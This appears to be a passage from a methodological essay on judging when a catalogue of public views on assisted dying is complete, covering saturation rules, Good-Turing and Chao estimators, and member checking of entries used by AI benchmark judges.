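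This is a recruitment problem, not bad luck. In a country divided evenly between supporters and opponents, the chance that 13 randomly chosen people all come from the same camp is one in 4,096. Snowball sampling could easily produce such a sample. Francis and colleagues warn of "spurious early data saturation" when a sample is too uniform, and recommend choosing the first ten people to represent the differences that matter to the study.

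The 30 Nigerian interviews in Guest, Bunce and Johnson's study produced only five new codes, but that doesn't show that a new group will add little on a contested question. The women in the two countries did similar work in large cities and answered the same questions, so they were hardly opposing camps. Two of the five codes were for women on a Nigerian university campus, who typically didn't call themselves sex workers or their partners clients. Guest, Bunce and Johnson treated these two codes as variations on existing ones, because the difference was in how the women described themselves. On assisted dying, a new group may bring different conclusions and reasons.

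The order of interviews can affect when saturation appears, so some researchers shuffle the transcripts before testing for it, as in nine of the 16 articles in Hennink and Kaiser's review. Shuffling helps if supporters happened to be interviewed before opponents, but not if no opponents were interviewed. The compiler therefore has to apply the stopping rule separately within each group that might think differently, and keep looking for groups that nobody has thought of.

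### Why the range does not carry over to assisted dying

Seventeen interviews are unlikely to uncover all twelve perspectives, even if they are carefully spread across supporters and opponents. If each person holds one overall position, nine interviews can't produce twelve perspectives, and 17 can do so only if no more than five interviewees repeat a view already heard. Even if all twelve views were equally common, researchers would need to interview an average of 37 randomly chosen people to hear them all. Real views differ in prevalence, which raises the number further.

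Small samples also work better when interviewees agree. Guest, Bunce and Johnson use consensus theory, which deals with knowledge that members of a culture share, to explain why 12 interviews might be enough. Under that theory, as few as four people can supply very accurate information if they know the subject well, because well-informed people tend to give the same answers. Four residents are enough to establish when the local market opens. But four well-informed people could give four different answers about whether assisted dying should be legal without any of them being mistaken.

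The usual standard of 90% is also poorly suited to a catalogue, because small samples tend to miss the less common codes. In Guest, Bunce and Johnson's study, the first 12 interviews contained 35 of the 36 most frequent codes but only 82% of the least frequent. That is enough for someone who wants to understand a group's main concerns, but not for someone compiling a catalogue, who also needs the rare views.

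*Exploring the parameters of "it depends"*, from the research organisation FHI 360, lists five things that delay saturation: loosely structured questions, a varied sample, a complex topic, the aim of finding the full range of variation, and an analyst who makes fine distinctions. Its deliberately exaggerated example, which is close to a catalogue, is a study of the full range of Americans' views on democracy, which "may never reach saturation". By contrast, it suggests that six interviews could be enough to learn the broad opinions of Latino Republican men in El Paso about a border wall. A catalogue of public views on assisted dying has at least three of the five features: a varied population, a complex topic and the aim of finding every view. Researchers compiling it can ask everyone the same questions, but they can't narrow the population or settle for the main themes without changing what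 the catalogue is for.

### A rule for the invented study

The researchers can combine the useful parts of these rules. They divide the 40 interviews among disabled people, hospice staff, members of small religious groups, and people who avoid hospitals. In each group they hold six interviews, then continue until three more in a row add no new perspective. This takes at least 36 interviews, which leaves at most four to follow up anything unexpected.

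The researchers have to code each interview before arranging the next, or they won't know whether the run has been broken. They also need to keep the main questions the same because, as Guest, Bunce and Johnson observe, new questions bring new answers, which keeps moving the point of saturation. If a hospice nurse raises something the interviewer then wants to ask everyone about, the researchers should restart the count in every group. They should also record how many reasons each person gives. If that number drops during the last three interviews, the interviewer may simply have stopped asking follow-up questions.

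Nine interviews can still miss a view. If the researchers choose people at random within a group, they have a 92% chance of including someone with a view that a quarter of the group holds, but only a 61% chance for a view that a tenth holds. If they run out of interviews while a group is still producing new views, they should report that group as unfinished and say what the last few interviews added.

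## Estimating how many perspectives are still missing

If a run of interviews turns up nothing new, that suggests few views are still missing, but it doesn't show how few. The researchers can estimate the number roughly from how many people hold each view, which they already know. In the invented survey of 60 people, 24 hold the most common of the nine views, and the other views are held by 14, 9, 5, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1.

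The three views that only one respondent held matter most for this estimate. Each would be missing from the list if that person had been out when the researchers called, so the survey probably missed some other views too.

Statisticians have turned this intuition into estimates of the number of missing views and of the missing mass, which is the share of people whose view isn't in the catalogue. The calculations below assume at first that the 60 people are a random sample, that each holds one view, and that the coders sorted the replies consistently.

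### The share of people whose view is missing

Suppose the researchers ask a 61st person. That person's view is new if none of the other 60 people shares it. Since the people came in random order, any of the 61 could have been the last, so the chance that the last person brings a new view equals the expected share of the 61 who are the only holders of their view. The researchers don't have the 61st reply, but the 60 they do have give nearly the same figure:

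missing mass ≈ views with one holder / people asked = 3/60 = 5%

If a share *p* of the population holds a view, the chance that *n* people all miss it and the next person holds it is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that exactly one person among *n* + 1 holds it is (*n* + 1)*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. Dividing the second expression by *n* + 1 gives the first. This is true however common or rare the view is, so it also holds when each expression is summed over all views. *Forking* (2026), a study of overfitting in language models, sets out this identity and uses it to predict how often new text will contain continuations unfamiliar to a model.

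This is called the Good-Turing estimate. Good (1953) published it for samples of animals in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, and suggested also applying it to literary vocabulary and chess openings. Good credited the basic formula to Alan Turing and noted that it works better when many species appear only once, so an estimate based on only three is less reliable.

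Good also corrected the estimates for individual species. Dividing each view's holders by 60 gives shares that add up to 100%, leaving nothing for unvoiced views. Good replaces *r*, the number of holders, with (*r* + 1) × *n*ᵣ₊₁ / *n*ᵣ, where *n*ᵣ is the number of views with *r* holders. For a view with one holder, this gives 2 × 1/3 = 0.67, so its estimated share falls from 1.7% to 1.1%. For the view with three holders, it gives zero because no view has exactly four. Good recommends smoothing the counts first, but nine views provide little data to smooth, so the researchers should rely only on the overall figure of 5%.

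Even the 5% estimate is uncertain. In the example, the three undiscovered views have 1.5% support between them, so the estimate is more than three times too high. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound from McAllester and Ortiz that holds for any population. With 60 people, it guarantees with 95% confidence only that the estimate is within 67 percentage points of the truth. Narrowing this to five points would take about 10,300 people. The bound covers the worst case, so the usual error is much smaller, but it is still a good reason not to report "5%" as if it were a measurement.

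The researchers can get a more reliable estimate by keeping the nine-view list fixed and surveying another random sample of adults. If four of the next 240 adults hold a view that isn't on the list, the estimated missing mass is about 1.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 4.2%.

The researchers can also predict how many new views more replies would add, using the Good-Toulmin estimator described in *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026). If they increase the sample by a fraction *t*, the expected number of new views is *tn*₁ − *t*²*n*₂ + *t*³*n*₃, and so on with alternating signs. For 30 more people, *t* is 0.5 and the estimate is about 1.4 new views. The formula becomes unreliable once the added sample is larger than the original. For 120 more people, the estimate is about minus 16.8 million new views, mainly because the most common view contributes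 −2²⁴.

### The number of missing views

A missing mass of 5% could be one view that 5% of people hold or fifty views that 0.1% hold. To estimate how many there are, the statistician Anne Chao used the views with two holders as well. Chao's 1984 paper, *Nonparametric Estimation of the Number of Classes in a Population*, estimates the number of unseen kinds as:

*f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

Here *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen once and *f*₂ the number seen twice. The reasoning is easiest to follow if every view is equally common, with an average of λ holders expected in the sample. The expected numbers of views with no holders, one holder and two holders are then in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. The researchers can therefore estimate λ as 2*f*₂/*f*₁, then divide *f*₁ by λ to estimate how many views have no holders in the sample. In the survey, λ is estimated at 2/3, which gives 3 divided by 2/3, or 4.5 missing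 views.

Some views are rarer than others, and the rarest are the most likely to be missed. *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to show that, whatever the prevalences, the expected number of unseen kinds is at least the number this calculation gives when applied to expected counts. Chao's estimate is therefore a lower bound.

For a sample of fixed size *n*, the bound also includes the factor (*n* − 1)/*n*, here 59/60. This brings the classic estimate to:

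9 + (59/60) × 3² / (2 × 1) = 13.4 views

A bias-corrected form replaces *f*₁² with *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1), and *f*₂ in the denominator with *f*₂ + 1:

9 + (59/60) × (3 × 2) / (2 × 2) = 10.5 views

The two forms differ so much because only one view has exactly two holders, and the classic formula divides by that number. Small counts vary by chance, and dividing by one that happens to be low produces a very high answer, so the classic form tends to overestimate in small samples. It gives no answer if no view has exactly two holders. Adding one to the denominator reduces both problems. In a large survey with 300 views seen once and 100 seen twice, the two forms would give almost the same answer.

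Changing a single reply shows how little these estimates have to go on:

| Change to the 60 replies | Missing mass | Classic estimate | Bias-corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 13.4 | 10.5 |
| Someone moves from the commonest view to a view with one holder | 3.3% | 10.0 | 9.3 |
| Someone moves from the view with two holders to the commonest view | 6.7% | no result | 14.9 |
| Someone moves from the commonest view to an entirely new one | 6.7% | 17.9 | 13.0 |

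The true number in the example is twelve, so 13.4 is too high even though it comes from a lower bound. The bound holds on average across many possible samples, but the estimate from any one sample can overshoot. From 60 replies, the researchers can reasonably conclude that they have probably missed at least one view, but they can't tell whether they have missed two or five.

*The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies Chao's method to music, explains that a minimum for the total gives a maximum for completeness. The classic form puts the catalogue's completeness at no more than 9/13.4, or 0.67, and the bias-corrected form at no more than 0.86. The true figure, 0.75, lies between them.

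### When people voice several views

Some respondents may find more than one position compelling, such as both the right to choose and the risk of pressure, and an interviewer may want to record both. Counting these as separate draws would be a mistake, because two views from one person are not independent the way two strangers' views are.

A version called Chao2 counts people instead of mentions. *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) traces it to a 1987 paper by Chao on estimating population size from records of which individuals were caught on which occasions. Ecologists now use it for records of which species appear in which plots or traps. According to R-universe's *Richness estimation*, the single-draw version, Chao1, uses the number of individuals of each species, whereas Chao2 uses the number of sampling units in which each species appears, however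 many individuals each unit contains.

In a survey, each respondent is a sampling unit. Let *q*₁ be the number of views that exactly one person voices, *q*₂ the number that exactly two people voice, and *m* the number of people. The estimate of the total is:

views found + ((*m* − 1)/*m*) × *q*₁² / (2*q*₂)

Suppose each of the 60 people may endorse any number of views, and together they endorse eleven. Someone who raises the risk of pressure three times in an interview still counts as one supporter of that view. Two of the eleven views have one supporter each, and another two have two each. The estimate is 11 + (59/60) × 4/4, or 12.0, and the bias-corrected form gives 11.3. Dividing *q*₁ by *m* gives the expected number of new views from the next person, here 2/60, or one new view for every 30 people.

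### Comparing two independent sources

Another check doesn't need to know how many people hold each view. Suppose a second team, working from published essays and forum posts, finds eight views on assisted dying, and six of them are among the original nine. The first list therefore contains 6/8, or 75%, of the views that the second team found. If that team's eight are a fair sample of all the views, the first list also contains about 75% of the total, which must then be about 9/0.75 = 12. The usual way to write this is:

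views in first list × views in second list / views in both = 9 × 8 / 6 = 12

Together the teams have found eleven different views, so the estimate leaves one that neither has found. The estimate depends heavily on how many views the coders decide both teams found. If they match only five, the estimated total rises to 14.4, and if they match seven, it falls to 10.3.

The sources must also be independent, which is hard to arrange. Both teams are likely to find the popular views and miss the rare ones, which makes the lists overlap too much and the estimate too low. Weller and colleagues saw this with lists of fruits. The method estimated 45 fruits from the first two people's lists, but the 33 people in the study named 62. Sources that attract different people make the estimate too high. If a campaign for legalisation yields four views, a religious newspaper yields four, and they share only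 one, the estimate is 16.

A fuller version of the method compares the whole pattern of matches across many lists and allows for some items being more popular than others. Weller and colleagues used this version on all 28 of their sets. They also estimated each total from the discovery curve, which tracks how many new items each extra person adds. The results often disagreed:

| Topic | People | Items found | Total from the discovery curve | Total from matches between lists |
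|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruits | 33 | 62 | 53 | 73 |
| Fabrics | 63 | 143 | 210 | 753 |
| Qualities of a good leader | 36 | 151 | 261 | 1,165 |
| Features of a good team | 36 | 136 | 297 | 1,615 |
| Cultural industries | 44 | 299 | 310 | 2,224 |

The curve for fruits gave a total below the number people had already named. The last three totals in the right-hand column come from a different statistical distribution than the first two. That distribution tended to produce estimates about ten times larger, with much larger errors. Still, reasons for favouring a law are more like the qualities of a good leader than like fruits, and for leadership the two methods differ by a factor of more than four. Much of the problem is probably that answers are divided too finely, since people can describe similar qualities in many different words.

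### Discovery curves in qualitative research

Tran, Porcher and colleagues (2016), in *Point of data saturation was assessed using resampling methods in a survey*, used the slope of the discovery curve to decide when a survey should stop. They took patients' written answers about the burden of medical treatment, repeatedly drew respondents at random, and calculated the chance that the next person would add at least one new theme. That chance was 32% after 30 people, 24% after 50 and 12% after 100. In their approach, researchers stop when the new information they can expect from another reply no longer justifies collecting it.

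By these figures, a team that has heard from 100 people would need about eight more replies to find another new theme, which is little work in an online survey but a lot in hour-long interviews. The figures also agree with the Good-Turing reasoning, by which a 12% chance of something new from the next person implies that at least a dozen themes had been voiced by only one person at that point. Like any figures from a finished dataset, they leave out themes that nobody in the survey mentioned. Guest and colleagues add that short survey answers are more constrained than conversation, and doubt that the results carry over to interviews.

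In *Quantifying Thematic Saturation in Qualitative Data Analysis*, Lowe, Norris and colleagues (2018) sought a formula for planning a study and checking its progress. They compared four models with different assumptions about how far one observation depends on another, and tested them on two datasets from interviews, focus groups and literature surveys. Weller and colleagues report that Lowe's team found that some responses were much more likely than others to recur, and that a study may never reach complete saturation. Lowe's team therefore suggested aiming for a set percentage of the themes.

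The model they preferred is called information weighting. If the average theme has prevalence *p*, the share of themes found after *n* observations is:

*pn* / (1 + *p*(*n* − 1))

With an average prevalence of 20%, finding 90% of themes takes 36 people. If every theme had exactly 20% prevalence and people's answers were independent, 11 would be enough. The last few themes take many more people to find. By the same formula, reaching 95% takes 76 and reaching 99% takes 396.

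Whaley, a pharmacy researcher who has adapted the model for interviews, quotes a form that estimates the total number of themes from the number found and the average number per person. For the assisted-dying survey, with one view per person, it gives 59 × 9 / (60 − 9), or 10.4 views. This is close to the bias-corrected Chao estimate of 10.5, but partly by luck, because Whaley's form ignores how many people hold each view. It would still give 10.4 if all nine views had six or seven holders, even though no view would then have a single holder and there would be little reason to suspect that any were missing.

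Lowe and colleagues report that the model gave consistent estimates across datasets and over the course of a project. This is reassuring, but consistent estimates can still be wrong, and nobody knew the true number of themes in either collection to check them against.

### Estimates from language-model output

Researchers have recently applied the same formulas to text that language models produce. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates how many distinct meanings would appear if a model answered one question repeatedly, since answers that keep changing in meaning probably indicate uncertainty. Its simplest estimator divides the number of meanings seen by one minus the missing mass. For the assisted-dying survey, this gives 9/0.95, or about 9.5 views. The result is lower than Chao's estimates because the formula treats unseen views as if they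 were as common as the average view on the list. The estimator is also undefined when every answer has a different meaning, so the paper proposes a hybrid estimator.

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, search for the best possible prompt for tasks such as judging whether a text is concise. They collect short instructions that measurably improve a model's performance, taking them from the web, a model's own suggestions and an existing prompt optimiser. They then use the bias-corrected Chao formula to estimate how many useful instructions they haven't found, and project how much these would add to the score. Midway through a run, their predictions of further improvement had errors of about 5%. This is encouraging, but it doesn't directly test their estimate of how many instructions are missing.

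Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that each source supplies its pieces in one batch, so the draws are not fully independent. This matters a great deal when a compiler asks a model for 20 different views on assisted dying, because the model will avoid repeats. Each view will appear once, and the estimated missing mass will be 100%. The compiler should ask for one view at a time in many separate conversations, then group the replies. Even then, the estimate covers only views that this model would eventually give in response to this prompt. Spangher and colleagues likewise limit their own results to what their sampling process "has not yet drawn".

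### How the assumptions fail

Like the stopping rules, these estimates cannot reveal a group that nobody asked. If all 60 respondents belonged to the campaign for legalisation, and their four views were held by 25, 18, 12 and 5 people, the estimated missing mass would be zero and the bias-corrected Chao estimate would be four. People who refuse to take part, or who keep an unpopular view to themselves, also make the estimates too low.

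Deliberately searching for unusual people, by contrast, makes the missing mass look larger than it is, because it finds views with a single holder much faster than random sampling would. This is another reason to calculate only from the random replies.

Respondents can also influence each other. In a focus group, one person may mention palliative care and three others agree, so four people now hold a view that only one would have raised alone. Text has a similar problem, because a writer who uses an unusual phrase once will often use it again. *Forking* compared its predictions with new text and found that the predictions followed the pattern of novelty closely but underestimated its level.

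Inconsistent coding can do the most damage because these estimates rely on the rarest entries, where one coder's decision counts most. Suppose a coder splits the risk of pressure, a view with nine holders, by the source of the pressure: relatives for seven people, hospitals for one, and a sense of being a burden for one. The list now has eleven entries, five of them with a single holder. The estimated missing mass rises from 5% to 8.3%, the bias-corrected Chao estimate from 10.5 to 15.9, and the classic estimate from 13.4 to 23.3. The split adds two entries to the list and raises the estimated number still missing by between three and eight, although nobody has said anything new. The estimated missing mass would be 100% if the coder gave every reply its own entry, and zero if the coder sorted them all into "for" and "against".

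Only three views have a single holder, so the researchers can check each one before calculating anything. A second coder can reread the three replies, and the researchers can ask the three people whether another entry already describes their view. If one of them accepts an entry held by five others, the missing mass falls to 3.3% and the bias-corrected estimate of the total falls from 10.5 to 8.5.

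### The objection that qualitative samples are not random

Guest and colleagues object to using probability theory to assess saturation. Most qualitative researchers choose participants for what they can contribute, so formulas that assume random sampling don't describe their methods. Even a random sample wouldn't fully solve the problem, because someone who expresses one theme in open conversation may also hold another. They add that many researchers lack the time or training for complicated statistics.

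The point about overlapping themes is weaker here, because a compiler who asks for each person's overall position gets one view per person, and Chao2 allows for more than one. The Good-Turing estimate is also simpler to calculate than Guest and colleagues' own rule, since it takes only one division.

The objection about sampling is harder to answer, and it applies even to surveys. Tran and colleagues looked at 100 studies with open-ended questions and found that 85% of the researchers had used a convenience sample, made up of whoever was easiest to reach. Such a sample cannot support the claim that 5% of *the country's adults* hold a view outside the catalogue.

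The share of interviewees whose views nobody else in the sample holds can be used to estimate how often further interviewees from the same source will bring something new. The estimate requires only that the next person could just as well have come earlier in the sequence. Volunteers who answer the same advertisement in no particular order roughly meet that condition. If three of 60 volunteers from a hospice charity's mailing list have views that no other volunteer shares, about 5% of further volunteers from the list should bring something new. The condition fails when researchers choose each interviewee in response to the last, as they do when they deliberately search for disagreement or when one interviewee recommends the next.

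A high estimate is therefore useful even from a narrow sample, provided that the researchers have ruled out over-splitting. If people on one mailing list still hold views that the catalogue lacks, the catalogue is incomplete for the whole country too. A low estimate from the same list would be a reason to move on to other groups, but it wouldn't indicate what those groups think.

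## Checking that each perspective is understood as well as named

So far, the researchers in the invented study have counted a view as found once one person has voiced it and a coder has labelled it. But a label is not enough to grade a model's answer, as the example of pressure on patients showed. Two studies have measured how much more data researchers need to understand a code than to name it.

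### Tracing nine codes through 25 interviews

*Code Saturation Versus Meaning Saturation* (Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi, 2017) used 25 interviews from a study of why people with HIV stay in medical care or drop out of it. All the patients had used the same veterans' clinic in Atlanta. The first 16 interviewed had not attended for at least eight months, and the other nine were still in care.

Hennink and colleagues read the transcripts in order, recording each new code, its definition and any change to earlier definitions. The first interview produced 53% of the 45 codes. They had 84% after six interviews and 91% after nine, and the remaining 16 interviews added only four codes. They also revised definitions as they read. "Too sick" first meant a passing illness that made someone miss an appointment, and they later widened it to include the exhaustion of living with HIV. They had made 92% of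 such changes by interview nine, so they put code saturation there, at the bottom of the usual range.

They then tested whether nine interviews were also enough to understand the codes. They chose nine codes central to the original study and followed each one through all 25 interviews, noting every new "dimension", or aspect of the issue. A code reached meaning saturation at the last interview that added a dimension. Four codes were concrete, covering practical matters such as travel time, and five were conceptual, covering feelings, attitudes and judgements.

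| Code | Type | Dimensions in all 25 interviews | Dimensions by interview 9 | Last new dimension at interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel well | Concrete | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Enough medication | Concrete | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Time | Concrete | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Work commitments | Concrete | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Comfort with virus | Conceptual | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Not a death sentence | Conceptual | 12 | 6 | 16 |
| Disclosure | Conceptual | 13 | 10 | 17 |
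| HIV stigma | Conceptual | 21 | 9 | 24 |
| Responsibility for health | Conceptual | 18 | 12 | 25 |

The first nine interviews supplied 27 of the 28 dimensions of the concrete codes, but only 46 of the 73 for the conceptual codes. Early interviewees described stigma as friends avoiding them and trouble at work. Patients' stigma toward themselves came up only in interview 13, and the stigma of dying from HIV only in interview 22.

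Hennink and colleagues conclude that meaning saturation took 16 to 24 interviews, but that range comes from just three codes: "not a death sentence", "disclosure" and "HIV stigma". "Responsibility for health" was still gaining dimensions in the last interview, so it never reached saturation. Concrete codes tended to reach saturation sooner than conceptual ones, with two exceptions. The conceptual code "comfort with virus" was complete by interview nine, while the concrete code "work commitments" was not. The study examined only nine codes, so other studies might not find the same tendency.

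How often a code came up made no clear difference to how many interviews it took to understand. Patients talked about stigma in more interviews than average, but it still took 24 interviews to understand.

The nine patients who were still in care added only one new code to the 45, but they supplied ten of the 101 dimensions in the table. A new group of people can therefore add almost nothing to a list of codes and still change what the codes mean. (Some of those ten dimensions might have come from any nine extra patients, because the researchers did not repeat the tracing in a different order.)

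### Focus groups and the need to hear from each kind of person

Hennink, Kaiser and Weber (2019), in *What Influences Saturation?*, did the same with ten focus groups of South Asian adults in Atlanta, who discussed diet, exercise and diabetes. Each group consisted of younger men, older men, younger women or older women. The first group produced 60% of the 50 codes, and the first four produced 94%. The researchers then traced a selection of codes, reported as 19 in one place in the paper and 17 in another.

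"Food taste" was complete after two groups, because everyone had the same complaint, that healthy food isn't tasty. No conceptual code was complete before the fifth group, and "cultural expectations" never reached saturation.

The fifth group was the first one made up of younger women, so by then the researchers had heard from all four kinds of people. After that, they learned nothing new about many codes. Even for a concrete code like "exercise barriers", each kind of person had added something different: younger men put education before exercise, older women knew little about its benefits beyond weight loss, older men mentioned the weather, and younger women needed someone to go with them. The number of people who discussed a code mattered much less. A code could be complete at the fifth group whether 51 people discussed it or only nine did. Hennink, Kaiser and Weber recommend two focus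 groups for each kind of person and found that a third added little.

The two studies suggest that an entry needs more data if it rests on values or feelings, or if its holders live in very different circumstances. Most views on assisted dying meet both conditions. "A person's life is their own" could mean one thing to a healthy student and another to someone who is losing the use of their hands. The claim that assisted dying already happens in secret is more concrete and probably takes fewer conversations to understand.

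The exact numbers are less useful to a compiler because both studies concerned health and drew on fairly uniform groups of people. Hennink and Kaiser's seminar slides, *Using Saturation to Estimate Qualitative Sample Sizes* (2023), still listed less uniform populations as a subject for further research.

### What a thin entry hides

Suppose a coder labels several replies "opposes assisted dying on religious grounds". This is a named code, but it gives only the source of people's reasons, without the reasons themselves. At least four arguments could lie beneath it:

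- God gives life, so nobody may choose when it ends.
- The commandment against killing applies to doctors too.
- The last weeks of life are a time for reconciliation, which an early death would cut short.
- A community has a religious duty to care for the dying, and offering them a lethal drug is a way of avoiding it.

Suppose a model writes, "Some religious people object because their faith teaches that life is sacred." A judge who has only the label will mark the view as represented. Someone who holds the first argument might agree, but someone who holds the fourth would not, because their objection is about what other people owe to the dying, which the answer doesn't mention. If holders of the two arguments would reject each other's statements, the label also covers more than one perspective, and the catalogue should list them separately.

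A single label can cover opposite meanings. In *Finding a path in a methodological jungle*, a study of resilience, the code with the widest range of meanings was "adapting to the disease". For some participants it meant managing everything alone, and for others it meant using the help available. The researchers found few new codes after 13 interviews, but needed 17 before the existing codes stopped gaining new meanings.

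Thin statements of this kind already appear in work on language models. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains small models to give several perspectives in one answer, and prints a sample answer about whether to drink alcohol as a Christian. Its religious perspective is that following Christian beliefs, "which may include abstaining from alcohol consumption, is important for some Christians". This leaves out why a Christian might not drink, such as believing that drunkenness is a sin or worrying about tempting a friend who is an alcoholic.

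The judge's instructions can make the problem worse. The same paper uses a judging prompt that lists reference perspectives and asks which of them an answer represents, directly or "through implied reasoning". If the reference is "religious grounds", a passing mention of the sanctity of life would probably count as representing it.

For another test, the paper changes the judging prompt of OvertonBench, the benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues. Under the original prompt, the judge decides whether a particular person would feel that the whole answer represents their view. Under the new one, it decides whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's opinion. The change makes sense because an answer that covers every view won't read like any one person's opinion, and the paper presents it as an adjusted setting, not a replacement for the original. But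 it is easier for an answer to include a matching perspective than to make someone feel represented. The judge does at least see what the person wrote, which gives it more to compare than a short label would.

Good agreement between automated judges and people doesn't rule out the problem either. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between their automated benchmark and human judgments, but rank correlation only measures whether two sets of scores come in the same order. If the judge were too generous to every model on the same thin entry, the order could stay the same.

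### Checking an entry with the people who hold it

The compiler can test each entry by asking the people who hold the view whether it is right. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write the position with its reasons and its limits, using everything that its known holders have said. The limits include exceptions and anything that would change their minds.
2. Show the entry to people who hold the view, one at a time, and ask what is wrong or missing.
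3. Revise the entry after each objection, then start counting again from zero.
4. Stop when five people in a row accept the entry unchanged.

For example, the researchers might replace "religious grounds" with separate entries, one of which begins as "Illegal, because God gives life and only God may end it." A hospital chaplain who holds this view asks them to add that patients may refuse treatment that only prolongs dying. The next person accepts the new version. The third, who is caring for her dying husband, says it makes her sound indifferent to his pain. The entry becomes:

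*Assisted dying should be illegal, because God gives life and only God may end it. Patients may refuse treatment that only prolongs dying, and doctors should relieve pain even if the drugs might shorten life.*

If the next five people accept this, the entry is finished.

The researchers should also ask each person which parts an answer must include for them to feel that it states their view. Otherwise, a detailed entry could make the judge too strict, since nobody would expect a model to mention all 21 dimensions of HIV stigma in a paragraph. In the example, holders might say that the reason is essential but the point about pain relief is not.

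People should see the entry by itself, not a model's full answer. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), which looks for answers that people on opposing sides of an issue approve of, notes that adding one group's perspective may lower another group's approval. Someone could therefore dislike an answer that states their own view well because it also states their opponents' view.

Asking participants to check findings is an established method called member checking. In *Member checking*, Birt, Scott and colleagues (2016) describe using it after interviewing 63 people with melanoma about their decisions to seek help. They wrote a four-page summary of the findings, with quotations and space for comments, and asked specialist nurses whether each person was well enough to receive it. Two people had died, seven were too ill and four had uncertain addresses. Of the 50 who were sent the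 summary, 28 returned it, and nearly all agreed with it.

Agreement like this can be misleading. Birt and colleagues cite a warning by Estroff that patients may accept a researcher's account as they accept a doctor's decision. Their covering letter therefore explained that the results were not final and invited changes. A compiler can also sometimes show people a version with a deliberate mistake, such as a ban on refusing treatment. If someone accepts that version too, their approval of the correct one is weak evidence that it is accurate.

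More detailed answer options also help. In *Cross-cultural conceptualization of a good end of life with dementia*, checkers could answer that a code fitted their data fully, fitted only in part, was absent but might fit, or did not fit. The lead researchers then reworded, replaced or merged codes. The checkers were fellow researchers, but an answer of "this is partly my view" would be just as useful from someone who holds the view.

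People who didn't help write an entry can also check it. In *A methodological assessment and reflection on member checking*, Rakowski, Cao Tien and colleagues (2026) checked their findings about the pressures behind illegal activity in a Vietnamese national park with 88 people, 52 of whom were new to the study. New people make the check harder to pass, because they can't simply recognise their own words. The researchers also found that language differences and unequal power limited the method. They split village meetings into groups of men and women so that people would speak more openly. For similar reasons, a hospice nurse should probably not check an entry in front of the hospice's director.

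The studies directly support some of this procedure. Hennink and her co-authors showed that naming a code takes less data than understanding it, and that tracing a code interview by interview reveals what is missing. They also showed that each relevant kind of person may add something. Work on member checking shows that researchers can take written findings back to participants and to newcomers.

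The rest of this procedure extends what the studies did. In both saturation studies, the researchers decided for themselves when they understood a code, without asking the participants. The rule requiring several acceptances in a row adapts the stopping rule of Francis and colleagues, which counts interviews that add no new beliefs. None of these studies tested whether a checked entry brings a judge's marks closer to those of the people who hold the view. A compiler could test this by asking a few of those people to mark some answers and comparing their marks with the judge's.

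Requiring five acceptances in a row is a compromise. If half of the people who hold a view would object to an entry, the chance that five in a row accept it is 0.5⁵, or 3%. If only a quarter would object, the chance is 0.75⁵, or 24%, and it takes 11 acceptances in a row to bring it below 5%. Critics dispute whether anyone can capture the full meaning of a view, but this procedure is meant only to find wording that most holders accept.

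### The cost, and why rare views come last

Finishing nine entries takes at least 45 acceptances. If each conversation lasts 20 minutes, that is 15 hours, plus the time spent on versions that people reject. This is manageable for one question, but a benchmark with 60 questions would need 900 hours.

Finding the right people is harder. In the HIV study, one patient could talk about stigma, travel time and medication in the same hour, so 25 interviews covered all nine codes. In the assisted-dying study, most people can explain only one view as their own. If understanding each of the nine views took interviews with 16 people who hold it, the researchers would need 144 interviews, split evenly among the views.

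Understanding a rare view takes at least as many informants as understanding a common one. In the HIV study, the dimensions of each conceptual code came from six to 12 interviews, and the frequency of a code did not predict how soon the researchers understood it. But three of the nine views on assisted dying were each held by only one of the 60 people surveyed, so the researchers can draft those entries but have no other holder to check them with.

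Refusals increase the number of holders the researchers must find. If 56% of people respond, as in the melanoma study, the researchers must approach about nine holders to hear from five. The table shows how many randomly chosen adults they would need to ask, on average, to find nine.

| Share who hold the view | Adults needed to find nine holders |
|---|---|
| 40% | 23 |
| 5% | 180 |
| 2% | 450 |
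| 0.5% | 1,800 |

For rare views, the researchers should recruit through communities and personal contacts, since this check doesn't need a random sample. Friends may share the same version of the view, so the researchers should ask each person to suggest someone who holds it for a different reason or lives in different circumstances. Essays and sermons by people who hold the view can improve the draft, but they can't replace having someone who holds it accept the entry, because their writers haven't seen the entry.

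Some entries will still be unfinished when the money runs out, and most of them will be for rare views. Dropping them would make the catalogue less complete, so the compiler should keep them, mark them as provisional, and record how many people who hold each view have checked its entry. A judge is more likely to give a model undeserved credit on these entries, because they are less detailed and few people have had the chance to correct them.

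## Objections to saturation as a test of completeness

The stopping rules and estimates so far treat perspectives like species in a forest, which exist whether or not anyone has counted them. If that comparison is wrong, the figure of 9/12 for the assisted-dying catalogue is meaningless, because there were never twelve perspectives to find. Braun and Clarke's argument in *To saturate or not to saturate?* gives some support to this objection. They developed one form of thematic analysis, a group of methods for describing patterns across interviews and other texts, and they think researchers who use their form should usually avoid claiming saturation.

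### Themes as the analyst's own work

Their argument has five steps:

1. Researchers who call their data saturated assume that meaning lies in the data, as pottery lies in the ground, and that they have dug it all up.
2. Meaning doesn't lie there. It comes from someone interpreting the data, and the interpretation depends on that person's theory and situation as well as on the words.
3. Codes and themes therefore change during the analysis. The researcher may rename, split, merge or abandon them.
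4. Another reading is always possible, even of an interview that the researcher has already coded.
5. "Nothing new" therefore can't mark the end of the analysis. Researchers stop when they judge that they have enough for their purpose, and they can't know beforehand when that will be.

Sim and colleagues use the second step to argue against formulas for sample size, and Braun and Clarke use it to argue against the idea that an analysis can ever be finished.

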